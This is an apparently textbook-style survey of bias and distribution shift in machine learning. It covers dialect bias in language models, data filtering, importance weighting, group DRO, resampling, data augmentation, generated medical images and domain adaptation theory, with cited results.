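African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). A model trained on so few examples may misinterpret the dialect or write it badly. It may also interpret a sentence correctly but rate the writer as less intelligent. More text in the dialect should help with the first problem but may not help with the second, because web text also contains prejudices about the dialect's speakers.

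*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the probabilities that six language models assign to different continuations of a text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole test, all six favoured standard English even when the context was in the dialect. The dialect's scarcity in training data could produce this result without any prejudice, because language models assign higher probabilities to common wording.

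The models had nevertheless learned something about the dialect. The researchers identified a direction in the models' internal activations that corresponded to it. Adding that direction while a model ran required no new dialect text and shifted the model's preference more than prompting or fine-tuning did.

Judgements about people are better evidence of prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* summarises a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans relatively positively when the text named their race, but judged them negatively when only their dialect revealed it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training may have taught the models what to avoid saying about race without changing how they respond to the dialect.

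The pattern persists in later work. Kondapally and Smerdon (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested which stereotypical traits models associate with tweets written in standard English and in the dialect. Each pair of tweets had the same intent, so a difference in traits is a response to the wording. Labelling the dialect made the bias worse. Fine-tuning the models to treat both versions alike reduced the average difference for some traits when the models judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when they compared two, as they would if an employer used them to choose between applicants.

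### How filtering and fine-tuning narrow a broad model

Developers usually filter out text and images that seem low in quality before training, and this can remove much of the data's breadth. Suppose 10% of a collection's images come from poorer regions, and a filter keeps a quarter of those but half of the rest. The share from poorer regions falls to 5.3%.

*No Filter* (2024) compared models trained with and without a filter that keeps only English text. The filter improved scores on ImageNet and on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, but lowered accuracy on images from the rest of the world, most of all on those from low-income and non-Western households. A developer who chooses a filter by its ImageNet score will therefore tend to choose one that widens the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues found that filtering images by CLIP's score for how well they match their captions also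 reduced cultural diversity, even with 100 billion examples to choose from. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that filters also discard African American English disproportionately.

Developers can also give rare languages a larger share of the training data. Wang and colleagues raised the shares of seven such languages, which ranged from 0.001% to 0.267%, to 1% each. Results improved considerably for those languages and on tests of cultural diversity, with little loss for common languages.

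Fine-tuning can narrow a model after training. Andreassen and colleagues (2021), cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness falls almost continuously during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a language model often relies on a reward model, which scores possible answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that reward models are on average 4% less accurate on text in African American English and often prefer standard English, so they can steer the language model away from the dialect.

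The effect depends on the data developers use for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on photographs from homes around the world narrowed the regional gap, but using X-rays with the hospital marker could teach a broadly trained model the same shortcut that other models learn.

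## Reweighting, resampling and training for the worst-off group

A developer who has to work with an unbalanced dataset can change how much each example counts in training. This requires no new data, but it has a statistical drawback, and in large networks it sometimes has no effect.

### Weighting examples by how common they are in the target

Let p(x, y) be the probability of an example in the source and q(x, y) its probability in the target. Suppose the developer multiplies each example's loss by q/p. The average weighted loss in the source is then

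Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ q(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y),

which is the ordinary average loss in the target. The technique is called importance weighting, and Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed its use under covariate shift.

Most of the ratio cancels when only one factor of the distribution changes. Under covariate shift the weight is q(x)/p(x), and under prevalence shift it is q(y)/p(y). Suppose 30% of patients have flu in January and 5% in July. In training a model on January data for use in July, patients with flu would get a weight of 5/30, or about 0.17, and the others a weight of 95/70, or about 1.36. Under subpopulation shift, the weight is a group's share of the target divided by its share of the source.

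In the earlier example of two models for groups A and B, the source was 95% A. For a target with equal shares, the weights are 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, for A and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for B. The weighted errors then match the models' true errors in the target, 15% and 8%, so a developer using the weighted errors would now choose the model that does better on B.

The method fails if the target contains cases that have zero probability in the source, because there are no examples to weight. It also fails under concept shift if the weights depend only on the inputs. A model trained on West Virginia's census records, weighted to resemble Maryland's population, would still learn how age and sex relate to employment in West Virginia. Weighting by the full ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) would correct this, but estimating it takes labelled data from the target.

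Even correct weights may change very little. In the two-clinic example, weighting the clinics equally changes the errors of a single shared offset from 0.5 and 9.5 units to 5 units for both. But if the model has a separate offset for each clinic, each offset depends on that clinic's patients, so the weights hardly matter.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives the general argument, which goes back to Shimodaira. At every input, the true relation has the lowest expected logarithmic loss, so it also has the lowest average loss for any mix of inputs. So under covariate shift, a model that can represent the true relation doesn't need weights, given enough data. Weights help models that are too simple to fit everyone and have to compromise.

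### What the weights cost

Weighting makes estimates less precise. Suppose a sample has 950 people from group A and 50 from group B, and a developer weights the groups to equal shares. A standard formula for the effective sample size, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits to Kish (1965), is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1:

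n_eff = 1 / [950 × (0.5/950)² + 50 × (0.5/50)²] = 1 / (0.00026 + 0.005) ≈ 190.

The 1,000 people have an effective sample size of about 190 equally weighted people. Almost all of the reduction comes from group B, whose 50 members now represent half the population. Even with a million people from group A, the effective sample size would not exceed 200.

The formula is a rough guide. The paper *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weights, points out that the formula assumes the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the formula's use in simulation relies on so many approximations that it is hard to defend as more than a rule of thumb.

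Partial weights are one way to limit the cost. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, consider a group that makes up a share π of the target and give it a share λ of the total weight in training. With n₁ examples from that group and n₀ from the other, they prove for a class of simple models that the extra loss in the target is at most

C₁ · (λ − π)² + C₂ · (λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀).

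The first term is the error from training for the wrong population. The second is the error from noisy estimates, and the expression in its brackets is 1/n_eff. The total is lowest when λ is between the group's source share and its target share. As the sample grows, the best λ approaches the target share.

In one test, models predicted income from 500 census records, only five of them from women, for a target population that was half women. Full weights reduced the effective sample size to about 20. Accuracy was 82.1% without weights, 81.3% with full weights and 82.3% with partial weights. Partial weights improved average accuracy only slightly, but results with full weights varied about four times as much between runs.

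### Why weights can fade in large networks

A large network may be able to fit every training example, in which case it can reduce errors on some training examples without increasing them on others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weights that ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

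A language model trained to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly, but the effect took over 100 passes through the training data to stabilise. Developers usually fine-tune that model for three or four passes, so reweighting can still matter in ordinary use.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain the fading with a linear model that has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than training examples. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. With two examples and parameters θ that start at zero, θ is therefore always of the form

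θ = a · x₁ + b · x₂.

Fitting both examples exactly gives two equations in a and b, which have only one solution unless the inputs are proportional to each other. The example weights do not appear in the equations, so they affect how training reaches the solution but not the solution itself.

Training a classifier with logarithmic loss eventually leads to the max-margin classifier from the camel example, which depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed this for fixed weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to weights that change during training, and proved a similar one for very wide networks that predict a number.

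Regularisation can restore the effect of reweighting. A penalty on large parameters stops the model from fitting every training example perfectly, so reducing the error on some examples again means accepting more error on others. But the penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training loss of a wide network still falls below a small number ε, its predictions differ from those of a network trained without reweighting by at most an amount proportional to √ε. Stopping training early can have a similar effect, because training ends before the fit is perfect.

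Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect of the weights. They also object that when a penalty is used, the weights' influence depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers have no principled way to choose. Removing examples from one class, in contrast, had a lasting effect on the predictions.

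### Minimising the highest group loss

Fixed weights require a developer to know, or guess, each group's share of the target. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) avoids this by choosing the model f with the lowest worst-group loss:

minimise over f: max over g of R̂_g(f),

where R̂_g(f) is the average loss on the training examples from group g. The average loss over any mix of groups is never higher than the loss of the worst group, so a low maximum protects against every change in the mix. It gives no protection if the people within a group change.

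Sagawa and colleagues train such models by alternating two steps. They first update a weight q_g for each group,

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · R̂_g(f)),

and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Then they adjust the model to lower the weighted loss Σ q_g · R̂_g(f). The constant η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, η is 0.1 and the weights start out equal. After one update they are 47.5% and 52.5%. After ten updates with the same losses they would be 27% and 73%.

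Group DRO also depends on regularisation, since a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on test images in 2019:

| How training ended | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | Blond hair, average loss | Blond hair, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
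| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

When models were trained to minimise average loss, regularisation worsened their performance on the worst-off group. A model that cannot fit every group well achieves the lowest average loss by fitting the smallest group poorly, and group DRO prevents this.

Small groups also have a larger difference between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

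After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on the blond hair task. Training with the same fixed total weight for each group reached 88.0% and 83.3%, so most of the gain over average-loss training did not depend on changing the weights during training. The difference was larger on the sentence pairs, where group DRO reached 77.7% and fixed weights reached 64.8%, slightly below average-loss training.

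### Throwing data away

A simpler approach is to cut every group down to the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with several alternatives in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method. The table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets and the mean across them. For the last column, the researchers chose the settings and stopping time by average accuracy, as a developer without any group labels might.

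| Method | Waterbirds | Blond hair | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments | Mean | Mean, chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Sample classes equally | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Sample groups equally | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
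| Cut groups to equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Removing examples until the groups were equal in size did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets, and each pass through the data took 5 minutes instead of 39. It also depended much less on regularisation, without which its mean worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling. Unlike reweighting, removing examples changes which ones lie nearest the boundary between classes.

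Group DRO did much better on the sentence pairs. Only about 7% of those pairs contain the negation words that act as a shortcut, but cutting the groups to equal size would leave only 9,126 of the 206,175 training examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding so much data cancels the benefit of removing such a mild shortcut.

Average-loss training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds here but 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison. Both teams used group labels to select models, so the wider search over settings probably accounts for much of the difference. A new method's large advantage over a poorly tuned baseline may therefore be weak evidence for the method.

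### Doing without group labels

Developers often don't know which group each person belongs to. Just Train Twice, one of the methods in the table, tries to find the neglected examples without this information. It trains a first model briefly, on the assumption that this model will rely on the shortcut and misclassify the examples that contradict it. It then repeats the misclassified examples between 4 and 100 times in the dataset and trains a second model. On average, Just Train Twice performed worse than sampling each outcome class at the same rate.

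Both methods still need group labels in the validation data, the held-out examples that developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels mattered more in validation than in training. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, every method lost at least 10 points of worst-group accuracy and the ranking changed. Group DRO then did worse than cutting groups to equal size, and Just Train Twice did worse than average-loss training.

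Yang and colleagues selected models by their accuracy on the outcome class they predicted least accurately, which requires no group labels. Across six datasets, the selected models' worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when selecting by overall accuracy. On one set of chest X-rays, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points. The method should work best when the worst-off group belongs to the class with the lowest accuracy, as blond men do.

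### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

That result comes from a 2023 benchmark in which Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random settings for each method and repeated the best setting three times. Their main comparison used no group labels in training or validation, so methods such as group DRO balanced outcome classes instead of groups.

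The methods helped mainly with spurious correlations and class imbalance. Average-loss training had a mean worst-group accuracy of 59.9%, and the best method, last-layer retraining on balanced data, reached 66.2%. But the entire gain came from four datasets: Waterbirds, blond hair and two sets of chest X-rays. On the other eight taken together, retraining did slightly worse than average-loss training.

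Scores improved little where the main problem was attribute imbalance, meaning that some kinds of people or images were rare. On one such X-ray dataset, average-loss training scored 68.6% and the best alternative 68.7%. Part of the reason is that balancing the outcome classes does not balance the groups within them. For example, the sentence pairs already had equal classes, and no method gained more than half a point on them. Group DRO gained over 10 points on the same task when Sagawa and colleagues gave it group labels. Yang and colleagues also found that group labels in the training data greatly helped methods designed to use them.

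When whole attributes were missing from the training data, the methods usually did not help and often did harm. The theory of importance weighting predicts this, because reweighting can only adjust the influence of examples already in the data. However, pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

Higher worst-group accuracy also tended to come with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes. Suppose a disease affects 5% of patients and a developer weights the training data so that the sick, as a group, count as much as the healthy. This multiplies the predicted odds of disease by 19, so a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a prediction of 68%. The model will miss fewer sick patients but raise many more false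 alarms.

Later work supports matching the method to the shift. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) resampled existing datasets to create many combinations of spurious correlation, class imbalance and attribute imbalance. It compared average-loss training, group DRO, repeating minority examples, discarding majority examples and logit adjustment, which encourages a wider margin for small groups. None of the five methods was best across all the combinations.

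They then trained a network to predict which methods would come within 5 percentage points of the best worst-group error, using features such as a dataset's size and the degree of each shift. Choosing methods by its predictions gave a lower error than always using any single method. The network may not work on shifts unlike those in its training data, and it needs group labels or estimates of them to measure the shifts.

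### Equality by making everyone worse off

Group DRO tries to keep the highest group loss low, not to make the losses equal. Methods that try to close the gap between groups can succeed without helping anyone. The two models for groups A and B had error rates of at most 25% on each group. A third model with a 30% error rate on both groups would have no gap, but both groups would be worse off.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They trained networks on celebrity photographs with a penalty for differences in true positive rates between men and women. As the gap narrowed, accuracy fell in every group. Lawyers and philosophers use the term levelling down for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off, but here the worst-off group, which the penalty was meant to protect, also lost accuracy.

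Their explanation divides error into noise, bias and variance. A network that fits every training example makes no errors on either group's training data, so a penalty calculated from those data has almost nothing to correct. The gap between the groups on new cases comes from variance, which the penalty does not directly reduce. The penalty can still narrow the gap by making the model worse, since a model that guesses at random has equal error rates for everyone.

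Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging methods by the accuracy of the worst-off group. They warn against using the lowest true positive rate instead, because a model that labels everyone blond gets a perfect score. Group DRO does improve worst-group accuracy, which rose from 47.8% to 88.9% on blond hair in the wider search, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. Zietlow and colleagues also recommend using held-out data to identify the group that needs help, then training on more varied examples from it to reduce the variance.

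When people compete for a fixed number of places, narrowing the gap between groups can still help the disadvantaged group, even if accuracy falls for everyone. This argument does not apply to a model that diagnoses each patient separately, because one patient gains nothing from another's wrong diagnosis.

### Correcting the mix before measuring the cost of fairness

An unrepresentative training set can also distort estimates of how fairness affects accuracy. Asiaee and Aryan trained models to predict income from 1,000 census records, 5% of them from women, and tested them on a population that was half women. Training to minimize average loss gave 74.8% accuracy. Adding a penalty for unequal rates of positive predictions raised this to 76.2%, so fairness seemed to improve accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

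They then trained a model with partial weights and no fairness penalty, and it was 77.5% accurate. The model with the fairness penalty was 1.3 points less accurate. They argue that the penalty had partly corrected the mix by indirectly giving women's records more influence. Weighting the records corrected it better. They therefore propose correcting the mix first, then measuring how much fairness reduces accuracy relative to the corrected model.

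The reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In their separate test with 1,000 records and 1% women, average-loss training was 82.3% accurate, and partial weights added 0.1 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with the much lower accuracy and larger gain in the first test. With 10% women, partial weights raised accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1%, and adding the fairness penalty then lowered it to 78.5%. In that case, correcting the mix barely changed the apparent loss of accuracy from the fairness penalty.

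The correction also requires developers to know each person's group and each group's share of the target population, and it assumes that nothing changes within the groups. Asiaee and Aryan warn against treating a measured loss of accuracy as an argument against fairness constraints, since a developer may have reasons to want equal treatment anyway.

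## Data augmentation and synthetic examples

Reweighting and resampling change how much the existing examples count. Data augmentation adds altered copies of them, such as rotated or recoloured photographs, and gives each copy the label of its original. Developers can also train a second model to generate new examples. Both methods depend on assumptions about which changes keep the label correct, and they can do harm when those assumptions are wrong.

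### What an altered copy assumes

If T is a random alteration, training on altered copies minimises

(1/n) · Σ E_T[ℓ(f(T(xᵢ)), yᵢ)],

where E_T is the average over all the alterations T can make. This makes sense only if T(x) has the same correct label as x.

In the hospital-marker example, the marker appeared on 80% of diseased scans and 20% of healthy ones. Suppose the developer tosses a coin for each scan to decide whether to paste in a marker or erase it. Half of the scans in each class now have a marker, so its presence multiplies the odds of disease by 50/50 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. A model trained on these scans gives a patient with the sign but no marker an 80% probability of disease instead of 50%, and the average loss at the new hospital falls from 0.65 to 0.50. Flipping the scans from left to right would not have helped, because the marker would still be four times as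 common on diseased scans.

Now suppose the images show skin lesions, half of them malignant. A ragged border appears on 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. A blue-black colour appears at the same rates, independently of the border. Random recolouring makes the colour useless to the model, just as the coin toss did with the marker. But colour is a core feature here, so the average loss rises from 0.37 to 0.50 at every clinic. The training data have the same structure in both examples, so the developer needs other information to tell which cues are shortcuts.

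Whether it is safe to augment text also depends on what the model predicts. Swapping "he" and "she" in medical notes may be harmless if a model predicts broken wrists from a description of the injury, but a model of breast cancer risk would lose one of its best predictors, the patient's sex.

### Targeting a known difference

Generic augmentations, such as random crops and flips, mostly alter features that vary about equally in every domain. They make a network less likely to memorise its training images, but often leave the traces of a particular scanner or hospital intact. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) proposes altering only features that differ between domains and don't help with prediction elsewhere.

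A fixed camera takes all its pictures against nearly the same background, so a network trained to identify animals in them may associate a particular tree with the species that walked past it. But the background also shows the habitat, which helps identify a blurred animal by ruling out species that don't live there, such as wild elephants in Guatemala. In one study, researchers cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also photographed that species. This randomised the trees but roughly preserved the habitat.

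They analysed the idea in a linear model with D training domains and unlimited examples from each. Let p be the number of features that vary between domains, and K the extra error, compared with the best possible model, from ignoring all of them. If D is smaller than p, a model trained without augmentation has an expected extra error of at least

K · (1 − D/p).

Generic augmentation has the same lower bound on extra error as no augmentation. Randomising every feature that varies between domains gives an extra error, K, that does not depend on the number of domains, D. With targeted augmentation, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D. For 200 domains, 5 useful features, 500 useless ones, and ten times as much variance between domains as within them, the extra error is at least 60% of K without augmentation and at most 6% of K with targeted augmentation.

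The table shows macro F1 scores on cameras and microphones that supplied no training data. For each species, F1 combines the share of examples that the model finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are right. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all species.

| Training | Animal photographs | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Best existing method tested | 33.3% | 31.8% |
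| Pasting onto any background | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Pasting onto a matching background | 36.5% | 37.8% |

On recordings from the original microphones, the two kinds of pasting scored 76.0% and 75.6%, so a test on those recordings would not have shown which one was better for new microphones.

Their third task was to find tumours in tissue slides, where the shade of the stain depends on the hospital. Randomly varying the stain colour raised accuracy at a new hospital to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best existing method. Varying the colour was appropriate because the shade came from the laboratory. The benefit was much smaller for CLIP, which scored 96.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 97.1% with the colour variation.

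A similar method works for brain scans. *A Contrast Augmentation Approach to Improve Multi-Scanner Generalization in MRI* (2021) describes a way to vary image contrast to imitate differences between scanners. With this augmentation, a model trained on uniform data performed comparably to one trained on scans from several scanners and centres.

### Distorting images to hide race

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tested whether distorting chest X-rays could stop a diagnostic model from using the patient's race as a shortcut. They rotated 194,359 X-rays of 44,953 Asian, Black and White patients by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect.

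Networks trained to recognise race had AUCs of 0.94–0.95 on the original images, and 0.71–0.83 when they were trained and tested on distorted images. For sex, the AUC fell only from 0.992 to 0.986.

The researchers then trained models to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. With distorted training images, the gap in error rates fell from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points between racial groups, from 20.8 to 17.9 between age groups and from 2.7 to 2.1 between men and women, but the confidence intervals are much wider than these changes. Some other gaps grew, including the gap in AUC between age groups, from 0.114 to 0.125. The average AUC for detecting the findings was 0.744 on original images and 0.724 on distorted ones.

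The results also fit poorly with the idea that hiding demographic cues made the models fairer. Race became much harder to recognise, but the gap between racial groups shrank least in relative terms. The gap between the sexes shrank most, even though sex remained almost perfectly recognisable. In a separate test on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, the gap between age groups fell from 27.3 to 12.8 points, but the test set had only 243 images.

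The method needs no demographic labels, and a hospital can use it without retraining a model, by averaging the model's predictions over distorted copies of each image. With twelve copies of each X-ray, the racial gap in error rates was 4.7 points. Such gains may not last in a new hospital. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing demographic shortcuts narrowed gaps on source data, but the fairness gains did not transfer under distribution shift.

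### Generated medical images

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing random noise in many small steps. Given a diagnosis, it can generate as many matching images as developers want. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues used such images to train diagnostic models in three fields. They kept each disease as common as in the real data. In pathology and dermatology, they also specified the hospital or demographic group and generated the same number of images for each.

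In pathology, the generator trained on labelled tissue images and 1.8 million unlabelled ones, all from three hospitals. At a new hospital, a diagnostic model trained with both generated images and random colour changes was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than one trained without augmentation. But it was only 3.2% more accurate than a model trained with the colour changes alone, so the colour changes, a simple targeted augmentation, accounted for most of the improvement.

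In radiology, the generator was trained on 201,055 chest X-rays from one collection and none from the target collection. The average AUC on the target collection rose by 5.2%, and the gap between men and women fell by 44.6%. The diagnostic model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness was trained only on generated images.

In dermatology, the researchers kept at most 100 images from the under-represented sex in the source data. Training with generated images raised the share of skin cancers the model caught by 27.3% on source data and by 63.5% on images from Australia. The gap between the sexes on the Australian images also shrank by a factor of 7.5. However, the generator had trained on unlabelled Australian images, so the Australian results do not show how the model would perform on an unseen population. Combining several hand-designed augmentations also improved performance but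 made the model less fair.

In *Addressing the Generalizability of AI in Radiology*, Brugnara, Jayachandran Preetha and colleagues (2024) describe a model that compares two brain scans of a patient with multiple sclerosis and detects new lesions. They developed it on 3,083 examinations of 669 patients, then tested it on 134 patients at another institution with different scanners. Using generated images raised the AUC from 0.938 to 0.955 on internal data and from 0.836 to 0.933 on external data. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) highlight the external improvement in their review of six studies, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*.

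The external improvement is large, but it was measured on one task at one outside institution, and no other study in the review used generated images. According to the team's model card, *Attention-based 3D CNN for detection of new MS FLAIR lesions* (2024), the generator made its images from scans in OASIS-3, a separate collection, so some of the improvement may come from the additional people in those scans.

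### What a generator cannot know

Suppose half of all dark-skinned patients with a certain cancer have a particular sign, but a dataset includes only ten such patients, three of whom have it. A random sample of ten will include three or fewer with the sign about 17% of the time. A generator that reproduces these data perfectly will show the sign in about 30% of its images. If a developer generates 10,000 images, that figure will look precise to within about one percentage point, but it will still be 20 points too low.

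Information theory provides a general rule. Let θ be the facts about a group, D all the data that went into the generator and S the generated images. Since S depends on θ only through D,

I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; D),

where I is mutual information. Generated images can't contain more information about a group than the generator's own training data did.

Generated images can still help a diagnostic model if the generator trained on data that the model never saw, like the unlabelled Australian images. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* (2025), a generator trained on scans of 9,170 patients at one centre supplied images to supplement a small, independent dataset. Generated images can also help a diagnostic model make better use of information already in its data, as other augmentations do. This is the likelier explanation for Ktena and colleagues'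 X-ray results, since their generator had no images from elsewhere.

A generator can also combine what it learned about dark skin from healthy patients with what it learned about cancer from light-skinned ones. This assumes that the cancer looks the same on dark and light skin. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (2026) notes that malignant lesions look different on different skin tones, so the generated images may be wrong for the patients they are meant to help. Ktena and colleagues warn that incorrect images of a rare combination of disease and group could lead a diagnostic model to make confident mistakes. They also say that generated images should only complement the collection of real ones.

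### Tests on scarce groups in 2025 and 2026

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to about 67,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They generated images from the findings in real radiology reports for every combination of sex and four racial or ethnic groups. They kept an image only if separate networks recognised the requested sex, race and age.

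The real data had the fewest images of Asian patients, at 2,452. The generator was also least reliable for this group, producing 97,903 usable images compared with about 156,000 for each of the others.

Pretraining a diagnostic model on the generated images and then fine-tuning it on the real ones worked better than mixing the two. The table compares that approach with training an ImageNet-pretrained network on real X-rays alone. The gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest AUC, where groups are defined by sex and age.

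| Test data | AUC, real only | AUC, generated then real | Gap, real only | Gap, generated then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (source) | 0.772 | 0.798 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.721 | 0.781 | 0.295 | 0.315 |

The gap grew in the Spanish data even though the model improved for every group there. In the Boston data, the model improved significantly for all eight groups defined by sex and race except Asian women, and the gap between groups stayed at 0.149. But the largest difference between these groups in how often the model declared sick patients healthy fell from 26 percentage points to 21.

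Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the balance of generated images matters, which the results above don't show. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, they generated 40,000 CT images for COVID-19, with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age group and diagnosis. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses.

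| Training images | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| 500 real mixed with 40,000 generated | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 generated, then 585 real | 0.805 | 0.524 |

When the generated images instead copied the original mix of groups, pretraining on them gave lower average scores than using real images alone, which suggests that balance helped. But the comparison with real data is less impressive than it looks, because the generator had itself trained on another 62,829 real images. Based on the paper's description of its data, those images also appear to have been the test set, which could have inflated the scores of models trained on generated images. The balance across ages is also doubtful, because a separate network recognised the requested age group in only 33–37% of the generated images, when guessing among the five groups would give 20%.

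The same team proposes using generated images to test models on groups with few real test cases. For groups with fewer than 1,500 images in a small real test set, scores were off by an average of 0.081 on generated images and 0.183 on the real ones. For larger groups, the errors were 0.178 on generated images and 0.070 on real ones. The reference scores came from a pool that included the generator's training images, so this test may also favour the generated ones.

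Generators can pass on the imbalance in their own training data. In *FairGen* (2026), diagnostic models trained on images from a standard generator did better on majority groups, such as people with lighter skin. A generator adjusted for fairness narrowed the gaps. On chest X-rays, the AUC for men rose from 0.71 to 0.74, closer to the 0.76 that the standard generator had given for women. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) describes a generator that makes images for combinations of sex, race and age. Diagnostic models trained with its images typically did better in all ten demographic groups than models trained with images from Moroianu and colleagues' earlier generator. This comparison does not show that generated images can replace real ones from a missing group.

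Skin images remain difficult to augment. Kabir (2026), in *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, adds 10,000 generated images of medium and dark skin to a public collection that has few images of darker skin. The generated images have the same mix of diagnoses as the original collection, so they don't show how common each condition is among people with darker skin. *Diffusion-based skin disease data augmentation with fine-grained detail preservation and interpolation* (2025) describes failures in which a generator exaggerated hair or lesion colour. Removing hair from the images before training partly helped, but removing colour could discard evidence for the diagnosis.

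## Domain adaptation and learning across several domains

Varying the colour of the stain on tissue slides helped because the researchers already knew how hospitals differ. When developers don't know what will change, they can try to learn this from data from several domains or from the target itself. They may have no data from the target, a few labelled cases, or only its inputs, such as a new hospital's scans that haven't been diagnosed yet.

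### A bound on the error in the target

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do in the target. For a yes-or-no outcome and any model h in a given model class,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ,

plus a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the developer collects more inputs. Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and the target. The divergence d(S, T) compares the inputs. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of the source and some share of the target, and ½ · d is the largest difference between those shares for any pair. The last term, λ, belongs to the best joint model, the one in the class with the lowest sum of source and target error. It is equal to that sum.

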